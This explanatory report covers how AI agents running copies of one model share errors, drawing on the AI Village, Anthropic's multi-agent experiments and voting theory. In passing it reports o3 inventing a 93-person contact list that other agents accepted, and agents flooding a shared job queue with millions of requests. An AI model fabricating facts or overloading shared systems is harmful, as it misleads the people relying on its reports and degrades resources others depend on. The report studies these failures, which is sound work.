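# Correlated and mutually reinforced errors among AI agents that share one model

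## Copies of one model and how they come to share a mistake

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can work towards a goal over many steps. Developers increasingly give long projects to groups of agents, and the easiest way to make a group is to start one model several times and assign each instance a role, such as programmer or reviewer. Agents that run the same model weights are copies, even if their prompts, roles or memories differ. Copies tend to make the same mistakes separately, and they also pass mistakes to one another through chat, shared files and memory. Either way, the group can agree on something false, and people usually take agreement as a sign that a group is right.

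Definitions of an agent vary. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 such systems, identifies agents by a combination of properties: little human oversight, the pursuit of high-level objectives through subgoals, direct action on the world through tools, and an ability to cope with vague instructions. Agents run in a simple loop, which Binksmith describes in *How the AI Village works* for the AI Village, a public project where agents from several developers work side by side. The software around the model, called its scaffold, sends the model a prompt about its situation. The model replies in a fixed format that picks one tool, such as a click at certain coordinates or a message to the group chat. The server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and sends a new prompt that includes it. The model's context is all the text available to it at one step: instructions, its own memory notes, recent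 messages and recent actions.

Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns a prompt into a reply. They therefore have the same knowledge, the same gaps in it, and the same habits for handling whatever their instructions don't cover. Copies on one project often share instructions too, but they don't share a context, since each has read different files and written different notes. The weights normally stay fixed while the agents work, so anything an agent learns along the way is stored in those notes and files. Two copies can therefore behave quite differently a month into a project.

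Copies can also differ by chance. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and the software usually draws one at random using those probabilities, so even copies with identical contexts can give different answers. But those copies share the same probabilities. If a prompt leads the model into some mistake nine times in ten, nearly every copy will make it, and comparing the copies will rarely expose it. When a copy makes a mistake that comes up only one time in twenty, the others will usually disagree with it.

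Errors are correlated when they fall on the same cases more often than they would if the agents failed independently. For two agents A and B, independence means that P(both wrong) = P(A wrong) × P(B wrong). Two agents that each fail on 10% of cases would then fail together on 1% of them. If they always failed on the same cases, they would fail together on 10%. Some of the excess over 1% comes from hard cases, which unrelated agents also tend to get wrong, rather than from sharing a model. A fair comparison for a pair of copies is therefore a pair of different models of about equal ability, tested on the same cases.

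### Three routes to the same mistake

Suppose that four copies of one model are building a booking website for a small theatre.

Suppose four copies of one model are writing a program together. Two of them, working on separate parts and without reading each other's code, need the date one month after a purchase. Both add 30 days, which is wrong for most months of the year. They make the same mistake because the model tends to handle dates this way. This is a common-cause error, meaning the same mistake made separately by agents that share a model, a prompt or an input. Shared instructions can cause one as easily as shared weights. If the opening prompt for all four copies leaves out the time zone, all four may assume the same wrong one.

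Agents can also pass a mistake to one another. Suppose one agent posts in the chat that the database stores prices in pence. It hasn't checked, and the prices are actually in pounds. The claim is a hallucination, something the model states as fact although nothing it was given or observed supports it. The agents in charge of receipts and refunds read the message and divide every price by 100. A fourth agent then finds the division in the receipts code, which looks like a second source for the claim. The first agent may later read the same code and count it as confirmation of its own message. The whole group now accepts the claim, and each agent that adopts it gives the others more apparent reason to believe it.

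The last way copies come to share a mistake is through wrong information from outside. The theatre supplies a seating plan that still shows a row builders took out last year. All four agents read the plan, and the website sells seats that do not exist. Strictly, this is also a common-cause error, since the agents go wrong separately, but the fault is in the material rather than the model. Replacing two of the copies with another developer's model might well catch the 30-day month, but it would probably not help with the seating plan, which would mislead a careful human programmer as well.

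*What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich's outside account of the Village and related research, describes an experiment from the paper *Agents of Chaos*. Two agents had to judge a suspicious request. Both relied on the same signal of identity, which an attacker might have compromised, and then treated their agreement as a second check. They rejected the request and happened to be right, but if someone had forged the signal, they would have agreed just as readily on the wrong answer.

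### Telling the routes apart

Two questions do most of the work: did the agents err before or after contact, and does the error recur when somebody isolates them?

Timing is worth checking first because it can often be established from the logs. If the receipts agent was already dividing by 100 before the message about pence went out, the message cannot have caused the error. If the agent erred only after reading a copy's mistake, that is weaker evidence about the cause, because a copy of the same model might well have made the same mistake anyway.

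Isolation tests whether a message from another agent caused the error. The investigator restarts the agent from a point before the contact, removes the message and everything derived from it, including shared code and memory notes, and repeats the run many times because the result of a single run may be due to chance. Suppose the error appears in 2 of 20 isolated runs and in 18 of 20 runs with the message. The message then accounts for most of the errors, and the model's own tendency for a few. If the count is 18 of 20 in both conditions, the agents did pass the error around, but this made almost no difference. An error that persists in isolation comes from the model, the instructions or the input, and the investigator can find out which by changing one at a time. Correcting the seating plan, for example, removes the phantom row but not the 30-day month.

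The Village has produced something close to this test, though for choices rather than errors. In August 2025 its agents competed to complete as many online games as they could in a week. They announced in the chat which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored more than they would have alone. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that when the organisers repeated the goal without information-sharing in the chat, the agents stuck with whatever game they had landed on first. The convergence therefore came from communication between the agents. Tekofsky doesn't give the number of runs, so the size of the effect is unknown.

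Agents can also converge without contact. The organisers have agents fill out an onboarding worksheet alone, before they meet the others, and publish the answers on profile pages. Four of these pages, AI Digest's *GPT-5*, *GPT-5.6 Luna*, *Claude Opus 4.5* and *Claude Opus 4.8*, list *Arrival* as the favourite film, and three of them name the same video game, *Outer Wilds*. The four models are different and come from two rival developers, and the agents answered before meeting, so chat messages cannot explain the match. Although a shared taste in films is not a mistake, agents that are not copies of one model can evidently choose the same answer out of thousands, presumably because their training overlaps.

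### The AI Village

The AI Village, which has run on weekdays since the start of April 2025, is the longest public record of agents working in a group. It is operated by AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI can do. The UK-based non-profit Sage is behind the project, according to the Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?*.

Each agent has an email account and its own Linux computer with internet access, and takes part in a group chat. The organisers usually divide the chat into two rooms, one for the most capable models and one for the rest. The agents also keep their projects in a shared code repository. Each agent has a private memory, which is text that it writes for itself and that the scaffold puts into every later prompt. The memory carries over from one goal to the next.

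The organisers post a goal in the chat and then rarely intervene, sending perhaps one to four steering messages a week. Many goals take weeks. The first, to choose a charity and raise money for it, lasted 38 days and brought in $1,984, according to AI Digest's project timeline. The agents spent four months, from July to November 2026, on individual assignments, such as gaining newsletter subscribers or helping every other agent reach its goal.

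The group began with four agents, which ran on GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and worked two hours a day. By late 2025 there were about ten. Kozobarich counted 27 in mid-2026, working eight hours a day.

The Village has limits as evidence, and its organisers state several of them. Tekofsky calls it "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment", meaning that it shows a behaviour can happen, but another run might have gone differently. Kozobarich compares it to a field site. The agents read the same chat every day, so almost any error they share arises after contact, and the timing question seldom has a clear answer. They also work from nearly identical instructions. Binksmith mentions that the organisers sometimes step in because they forgot to explain part of the set-up in the prompt. Such an omission affects every agent at once, whatever model it runs, and the resulting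 confusion could be mistaken for a general weakness of AI agents.

The evidence from the Village is also limited because in 2025 it ran only one instance of each model, with one memory, so the model's own tendencies can't be separated from the effects of its accumulated notes. In Tekofsky's example, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded a series of interface errors in its memory and came to expect that the next misclick would be a system bug too. Running a second copy with an empty memory could show whether a fresh instance of Gemini would have developed the same expectation.

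Outside researchers can check some of this themselves, since AI Digest shares a nearly complete export of the Village's data with researchers on request. In the notes to the *AI Village dataset*, the organisers warn against confusing changes in the scaffold with changes in the agents' behaviour. The two are harder to tell apart because the scaffold's code is not public.

The Village provides good evidence that errors can spread between different models. For example, OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person contact list, and every other agent came to accept it. This evidence applies to copies only by analogy. Copies might pass such a claim along more easily because they find the same things plausible, but the Village record cannot confirm this.

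### Copies and near-copies in the Village

By December 2026 the Village had grown again. The charts on the GPT-5.6 Luna page, which leave out some of the newest arrivals, list 38 agents, and no model appears twice. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna are different models, though participants repeatedly mixed them up. The roster is still less varied than its size suggests, because fourteen of the agents are Claude models and twelve are GPT models. Same-family models, meaning different models from one developer's line, may share some weaknesses without sharing weights. As a small sign of this, Binksmith reports that the organisers had to add reminders for the Gemini agents in particular, against mistakes they kept making, such as trying to click and type in one response. The other agents had almost the same instructions and did not need the reminders.

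From 1 to 8 June 2026, according to AI Digest's *Fine-Tuned Leader*, the Village also contained a near-copy of one of its agents. The agents had fine-tuned a version of the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 to lead them, and the ordinary Kimi K2.6 was still taking part. The two were not strictly copies, because fine-tuning changes the weights. The new leader was at first too confused about itself to speak to the others. AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader* reports that the organisers doubted fine-tuning was to blame, because the ordinary Kimi showed mild signs of the same confusion. The ordinary Kimi had shown none when it first joined, so if its weights had not changed since then, something in the surroundings of both agents must have contributed.

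The Village has had one pair of agents running the same model. Claude Opus 4.5 joined on 25 November 2025 and was still there a year later. On 26 January 2026 the organisers added a second instance, with its own memory, to find out whether the Village's scaffold was holding the models back. The second instance ran in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line programming tool. Binksmith writes that the organisers noticed no major difference in competence over four months. The second instance does not appear in the December charts.

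The original agent worked mainly by clicking through a browser, while the newcomer typed commands and wrote scripts. During a contest to find breaking news, the newcomer wrote a script that collected more than 400,000 old notices from the US government's Federal Register and counted them as stories. AI Digest's *Opus 4.5 (Claude Code)* attributes this tendency toward bulk automation to the scaffold. The original's later record makes that doubtful, because it also produced huge amounts of unneeded output, despite having a different scaffold and a different memory. From late May 2026 it wrote numbered "fragments" of reflection, thousands a day at first, and the numbering eventually passed 845,000.

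That looks like a common cause in the weights, but it doesn't prove one. The original had spent months in the same Village as its copy and could have read about the 400,000 stories. Both accounts are also summaries written by Claude models, and they carry a warning about possible inaccuracies. To find out, researchers could run several fresh instances of Opus 4.5 in isolation, give each a counter and a loosely worded goal, and see how many start counting.

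## Identical mistakes made without any contact

Two copies of a model can make the same mistake without ever exchanging a message. This can happen because both draw their next words from nearly the same probabilities while their contexts remain similar.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects each draw. If two fragments have scores a and b, the odds of drawing the first over the second are exp((a − b)/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose the model favours a wrong answer by 99 to 1 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the odds rise to about 9,800 to 1. At T = 2, which is high enough to make a lot of text incoherent, they are still about 10 to 1. A strongly favoured wrong answer therefore remains the likely one at most temperature settings. Wording varies much more, since many phrasings usually have similar scores and lead to the same conclusion. Two copies may write programs with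 no variable names or comments in common, but if both add 30 days to get "one month later", the programs will go wrong on the same dates.

Experiments with temperature fit this account. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested small open-weight models on Fermi questions. These ask for a rough estimate of something nobody is likely to know exactly, such as how much coffee people drink at a conference. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 for four of the models more than quadrupled the typical spread of answers within a team of ten copies, but it changed the error of the team's combined estimate by about 1% at most. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), four models answered 1,094 questions at temperature 0 and again at 1, and the share they recalled in full changed by less than half a percentage point. Eleven models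 in *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, showed no significant change in their choices between temperature 0 and the settings their developers recommend.

Copies also tend to guess alike when they lack the information to answer. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) removed the passages from nine randomly chosen reading-comprehension questions and asked GPT-4o each question 1,200 times, with the three options in random order. On three of the nine, GPT-4o picked the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. Polling 20 copies on one of these three questions would usually have produced a unanimous wrong answer.

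Open-ended requests, where no answer is wrong, also produce a lot of repetition. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 such requests and converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to one request was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this threshold is too low, because between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that express different ideas also exceed it just by responding to the same request. The pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. Schaeffer and colleagues also gathered 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer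 models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river.

### Anthropic's groups of agents

Agents at work converge in similar ways. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes several groups whose members made the same choice out of a very large number of options. In an early version of one experiment, 30 agents running the same model came online together to build a computer game. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate, named line of work) in the code repository, and all eighteen called it "mvp-game-loop". The name is sensible for an agent working alone and becomes a mistake only when many agents choose it for the same repository.

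In a writers' workshop, agents wrote short fiction and criticised one another's work. Anthropic gave them no guidance on what to write about, and several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Borrowing can hardly explain why the title appeared in separate runs, though an agent might have borrowed it from another in the same run.

The agents in another swarm were told to work together and to each create something impressive. Over half of them built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a self-hosting compiler, which translates program code, including its own. Agents with similar projects hit similar failures, even though they could have warned one another. Of Anthropic's examples, this is the closest to a common-cause error in ordinary work. But Anthropic doesn't say what the failures were, and some may be problems that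 anyone writing a compiler would run into.

The most damaging case was an experiment in which agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other means of coordinating, they quickly set up background programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, about one in 20,000.

Shared weights may not be the main cause of the flood of requests. Asking more often gives anyone an advantage when a queue is full, so different models, or people, might have done the same. Anthropic gives no figures for mixed groups in any of these set-ups, so it is unclear how much of the convergence comes from using copies of one model. Its agents also settled on one strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by defecting (betraying the other), but both do worse if both defect than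 if neither does. They all defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards, but they could talk to each other in that game, so contact may explain why they chose the same strategy.

Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their model, scaffold and context, so agents that match on all three will act very similarly. It expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. In the AI Village, separate Claude agents have come up with similar inventions despite their different histories, though they run different Claude models and read the same chat.

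### Errors that repeat across samples

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied factual mistakes that a model repeats every time it is asked the same question. They recorded the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when the software always picks the most probable next fragment of text, and then drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. If the greedy answer was wrong, they classed the error as self-consistent when all 15 others meant the same thing as the greedy answer, and as inconsistent when even one differed. Two answers counted as the same if each implied the other.

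The test covered nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, with questions on science and trivia. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. The larger models therefore made fewer mistakes overall, but copies of them would repeat a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

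Repeated sampling usually detects hallucinations by asking a question several times and distrusting answers that vary, so it misses these errors, where the answers agree. One such method, which measures how much the samples differ in meaning, separated right from wrong answers well when the errors were inconsistent. With self-consistent errors, it performed at about chance and sometimes below it.

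Tan and colleagues do not establish the causes, but they suggest misconceptions common in the training data or biases that developers introduce in later training. The models date from 2024 and were sampled at a fairly low temperature, 0.5. Some of the errors would probably vary between samples at a higher temperature.

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) studied copies directly and found a similar trend in much newer models. It used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and depend on hints from the others. Each player followed one of two hidden conventions. Under convention A, a colour hint meant "play" and a number hint meant "keep", and convention B reversed these meanings. Copies of a model read the same record of two opening rounds, and each inferred which convention every player was using.

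Where the record contained evidence, GPT-5.4-mini misread 32% of the players and Claude Opus 5.5 only 11%. But when one copy of GPT-5.4-mini misread a player, the other three all misread that player too 41% of the time, compared with 78% for Opus 5.5. The probability that three copies would all misread the same player differed less, at 16% for GPT-5.4-mini and 9% for Opus 5.5. At maximum reasoning effort, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens per answer, but it was no more accurate where it had evidence, and its copies shared their errors as much as before.

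The copies also shared a default. About a quarter of the players had received no hint, so the copies could not infer these players' convention from the record. Most copies answered "A" for them, the convention listed first in the prompt. When Beaumaster and Schrater swapped the two definitions, the default mostly stayed with the label "A", so it had little to do with what the convention meant in the game.

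Much of the overlap in Hanabi arises because some players are harder to read rather than because the copies share weights. A statistical model based only on each player's difficulty and each AI model's accuracy predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate for independent observers. For the two least accurate models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the copies' joint errors did not exceed this prediction. For Opus 5.5, the most accurate model, they were 1.66 times the prediction, so shared weights seem to matter most for that model.

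Fortuna and Bertalanič's study of Fermi questions compares copies with different models on the same items. They collected 2.51 million estimates from 15 models on 529 questions, all before any agent had seen another's answer. They measured each error in orders of magnitude and divided it into two parts:

error of one answer = the model's average error on that question + the deviation of that answer from the average

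In the typical model, the first part accounted for about 91% of the variation in error across questions. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.591 for two answers from different models. Hard questions and widespread misconceptions can explain the lower figure. The gap between the two correlations measures what sharing a model adds, but only roughly, because the models were not equally accurate.

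The second part of the error, by contrast, had almost no correlation between two copies answering the same question, as one would expect from independent draws. The copies drew independently, but from a distribution centred on the wrong number. All 15 models, for example, tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones.

Fortuna and Bertalanič could not detect any closer match between same-family models than between unrelated ones. All their models were small by current standards, with at most 72 billion parameters, and ran without extended reasoning.

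### Different models with the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025), the largest study of shared errors, compares different models, so it bears only indirectly on copies of one model. It examines more than 350 models, mostly through multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, it measures how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

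On the Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models, pairs of models chose the same wrong option on an average of 60% of the questions both got wrong. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, pairs agreed on 42%, against 12.7% for random choice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question about Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

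Models from the same company agreed more than models from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. On Helm, agreement also rose by about 5.5 points with each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy, after Kim and colleagues controlled for company. More accurate models gave more similar wrong answers even when their developers and architectures differed.

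Kim and colleagues do not establish why accurate models tend to make the same mistakes. One likely reason is that these models answer the easy questions correctly, so their remaining errors fall on questions with an especially tempting wrong option. Some wrong options may also be close to the truth, and the models that are strongest in the subject will tend to choose them. Developers may be converging on similar training data and methods as well.

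Faulty answer keys also contribute, since two accurate models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong. Bradley looked for such cases in MMLU-Pro, the test that supplies the questions on the Hugging Face leaderboard. He found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models had chosen the same option marked wrong. In six, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers these exceptional, and in most cases of agreement the key was right.

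A more serious objection to the comparison with random choice is that some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would tend to pick the same ones. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the same leaderboards with a baseline that accounts for the difficulty of each question and each answer option. Garg also co-wrote the earlier study. Under the new baseline, the excess agreement shrank greatly and became slightly negative for some pairs of models.

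This correction can also hide the correlations it is supposed to measure. Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' answers, so a misconception that all the models share looks like a hard question. When they included only OpenAI's models, the correlations between those models nearly disappeared, then returned as the researchers added models from other developers. In the extreme case of a sample made up entirely of copies, every shared error would be counted as difficulty and the copies would appear independent, much as they do in the second part of Fortuna and Bertalanič's sum.

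Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to avoid this by estimating, for each pair among 38 models, how tempting the wrong answers were to the other 36. The pairs still agreed more than this baseline predicted, by about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum possible. Some of the agreement Kim and colleagues found is therefore probably real, though less than the comparison with random choice suggests.

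Two different models can fail on largely different questions and still tend to agree where they both fail. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This low figure can fit with the results of Kim and colleagues because the measures are very different. Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models get wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues include questions that the second model may get right. Kim and colleagues also use multiple-choice questions, which have few wrong answers to choose from, while Tan and colleagues let models write any answer.

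Copies presumably agree on their errors at least as often as different models do, and the correlations of 0.906 and 0.591 support this. But the 60% from Helm is not an estimate for copies.

### How context separates copies

Most of these results concern single answers, but an agent takes many steps. Everything it writes becomes part of its context, so a chance difference in wording can grow into a difference in behaviour. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) recorded 60,000 runs of programming agents on 500 software-repair tasks. Repeated runs of the same agent on the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of their text.

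In one pair of runs, the model Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The temperature was 0, which in theory removes chance, but small numerical differences in the hardware and software still affect the result. The first 93 fragments of output were identical. Then one run continued with a plan to search for a particular piece of code, and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run went straight to a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, understood the code better and solved the task.

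The overall results for copies fall between what identical and independent attempts would produce. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on average in a single attempt. Over five attempts, at least one succeeded on 52.9% of the tasks, and all five succeeded on 15.5%. If every attempt at every task had an independent 34.4% chance of success, those figures would be about 88% and under 1%. Retrying helped, but all five attempts failed on 47% of the tasks, and the figures don't show whether they failed in the same way.

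Judgements can also vary between samples. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), a study of models that check program code, found that one reading by an auditor model caught 10.7% of the defective programs. Eight separate readings of the same material together caught 30.0%, but also raised more false alarms. Repeated sampling can therefore help when a model is unsure, though it does little against an error that appears in nearly every sample.

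Copies can become different through their work, as happened when Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to find software vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them could use a shared forum and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each submission was valid and new. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of vulnerability.

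Anthropic compared this swarm with independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. With Claude Mythos Preview as the model, the swarm found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 21. Only 12 appeared in both sets, and Anthropic describes the two methods as largely complementary.

The comparison was unequal because the swarm used 27 million tokens and the independent agents used 6.5 million. Roughly half of the vulnerabilities the swarm found were also outside the core directories that the independent agents were told to search. Within those directories, the two methods cost about the same per vulnerability.

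The size of the overlap also depends on which set it is measured against. The twelve shared vulnerabilities are under 5% of the swarm's finds but 57% of the independent agents' finds. The swarm found many vulnerabilities that the independent agents missed, as one would expect with four times the tokens and a wider area to search. On the code that the independent agents covered, copies working in quite different ways often found the same vulnerabilities.

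The agents could specialise because they saw on the forum what others were doing. The swarm that set out to create something impressive could also communicate, yet over half of its members chose one of two projects. A likely reason is that the vulnerability search rewarded only new finds, so an agent gained nothing by repeating another's work. The other swarm seems to have had no similar incentive to avoid building a second ray tracer.

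People who set up a group of agents can also vary the agents' contexts from the start. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse. For the same reason, Tieman and Markou argue that comparisons between agents should cover the whole configuration, including instructions, memory, tools and history, not just the model.

However, a different context helps only if it changes the part of the task that causes the mistake. Different memory notes will not stop two copies from adding 30 days to a date if neither set mentions the length of months. In Hanabi, Beaumaster and Schrater swapped the two convention labels for half of the copies in each team. The copies then no longer all shared the same default guess about players who had received no hint. In all 12 comparisons, the teams still did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent,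 though only three of the differences were statistically significant.

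## How many independent opinions a group of copies provides

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, applies to a majority vote between one right answer and one wrong answer. It assumes that the voters err independently and that each is right with the same probability, above one half. The majority is then more reliable than any single voter, and its chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each agent errs on 18% of questions, a vote of three independent agents errs on 8.6% and a vote of nine on 1.2%. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, larger groups do worse.

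Copies usually violate the independence assumption, even if they have not discussed the question before voting. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models voted five times on behalf of each person. Claude cast the same vote all five times for more than 99% of the people, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. The error rate for the group that the models represented worst was statistically the same with five runs as with one, although the extra runs should have made the majority more accurate if the errors were independent.

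### Correlation and the effective number of agents

Suppose that two agents have the same error rate p, and score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The correlation r between their errors is the amount by which P(both wrong) exceeds p², divided by p(1 − p), the variance of one agent's score. Rearranging gives the chance that both fail:

P(both wrong) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

If two agents each err with probability p and their errors have correlation r, both err on the same case with probability p² + rp(1 − p). When r = 0, this equals p², the same as for independent errors. When r = 1, it equals p, because whenever one agent errs, the other does too. Two agents that each err on 10% of cases, with a correlation of 0.5, err together on 5.5% of cases, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

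A similar calculation works for a larger group. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the average of n correlated scores as p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r). Independent agents would have a variance of p(1 − p) divided by their number. Setting the two equal shows how many independent agents would give an average as stable as that of the n correlated ones:

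effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

However many copies are added, the effective number of independent opinions never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation between them. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of repeated attempts by one model at competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. At the same correlation, a thousand attempts would be equivalent to only 3.3. Telling the model to use a different strategy on each attempt, such as working backwards, did not solve the problem of correlation.

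Fortuna and Bertalanič's correlations for Fermi questions imply even fewer independent opinions. Ten copies, with a correlation of 0.906, are worth 1.1 independent agents, while ten different models, with a correlation of 0.591, are worth 1.6.

Panels of AI judges, which rate the output of other models, do somewhat better, but they consist of different models, so their figures are not estimates for copies. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, and the nine in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), from seven model families, were equivalent to about 2.2. The closest thing to copies was a pair of Qwen judges in the first paper whose training differed only in random seed. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models.

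Ignoring the correlation can make a weak result look statistically significant. In one example from the same study, ten judges each voted on 100 pairs of responses. A test that treated the 1,000 votes as independent gave a z-score of 2.03, just over the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Treating each pair as one observation gave 1.52, well below the threshold.

Correlation also matters when copies vote alongside other models. *Hidden Clones* (2026) points out that a large family of models whose errors are almost perfectly correlated provides about one effective vote, but an ordinary count gives every member a vote. Six copies of one model can therefore outvote five different models while providing little more information than a single copy.

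### Why joint failures exceed the independent figure

The theory of why separate attempts fail together comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program separately and a voting mechanism compares the outputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have again begun experimenting with many versions of a program, now that language models have made them cheap to write.

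Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail together even when their authors work entirely separately. Some inputs are simply harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs people might write that would fail on input x. For any given input, two programs picked at random fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives:

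P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, joint failures are more common than they would be if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected from independent coins, because when one lands tails, it is more likely that both are under the second condition.

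The model suits copies of a language model well. Copies with the same context have the same probability θ(x) of erring on case x, but they draw their answers separately, so their errors are independent once the case and context are fixed. Comparing the two formulas for joint failure shows that r × p(1 − p) equals the variance of θ. The correlation therefore depends on how unevenly the model's errors are spread over the cases.

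Copies of an ordinary program all succeed or all fail when they get the same input in the same state, but they can still help if their states differ. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records from Tandem computer systems, which ran two copies of the same software on separate machines. The systems survived 82% of failures caused by software, since many faults only appear in particular states and the two machines were rarely in identical ones. Agents with different contexts may benefit in the same way.

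### A worked example with 100 questions

Suppose that copies of a model answer 100 yes/no questions. On 80 of them each copy errs 5% of the time, and on the other 20 it errs 70% of the time. One copy's overall error rate is:

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 18%

Two copies both err on a given question with probability:

0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.70² = 10%

If two copies that are each wrong 18% of the time made errors independently, both would be wrong on 0.18², or 3.2%, of questions. Almost all of the joint errors occur on the 20 hard questions, where voting lowers accuracy because the majority is usually wrong.

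| Agents voting | Error rate if independent | Error rate for the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 16.3% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 16.8% |
| 9 | 1.2% | 18.0% |
| Very many | close to 0% | close to 20% |

A vote of three copies is slightly better than one copy because it removes most of the errors on easy questions. Few of those errors then remain, so additional copies mainly make the wrong answer more likely to win on hard questions. With nine copies, the vote is no better than a single copy. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in some of their examples, where an intermediate number of programs did best. In general, as the number of copies grows, the vote's error rate approaches the share of questions that a single copy is more likely to get wrong than right.

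Agreement among copies is also weaker evidence than agreement among independent agents. Three of these copies give the same answer to about 76% of the questions, and that shared answer is wrong 9% of the time. If three independent agents had the same overall error rate, their unanimous answers would be wrong only 1% of the time.

The three copies disagree on the remaining 24% of questions, and just over half of those disagreements are on the 20 hard questions. Anyone polling copies could therefore use disagreement to pick out questions for a closer look, although this would miss the errors that nearly every copy makes.

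The effective number doesn't by itself show whether a vote will help. In the example, r is 0.46, so no number of copies counts as more than 2.2 independent agents. But among the 20 hard questions alone, the error rate is the same for every question, so r is zero. Nine copies then count as nine independent agents, and their vote is wrong 90% of the time. A low correlation only means that errors don't cluster on particular questions within the chosen set. To know whether a vote will help, one also needs to know on what share of the questions a copy is more likely to be wrong than right.

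A simple majority may not be the best voting rule. If passing faulty code does far more harm than rejecting good code, a group might require every copy to approve the code. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which fits a model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, finds that correlated errors can change which threshold is best. A threshold chosen by assuming independent errors may therefore be too strict or too lenient.

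### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of independence comes from *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), for which Knight and Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Once a program passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

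The programs failed on an average of 0.07% of the tests, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened only about 126 times. On two tests, eight of the 27 programs failed.

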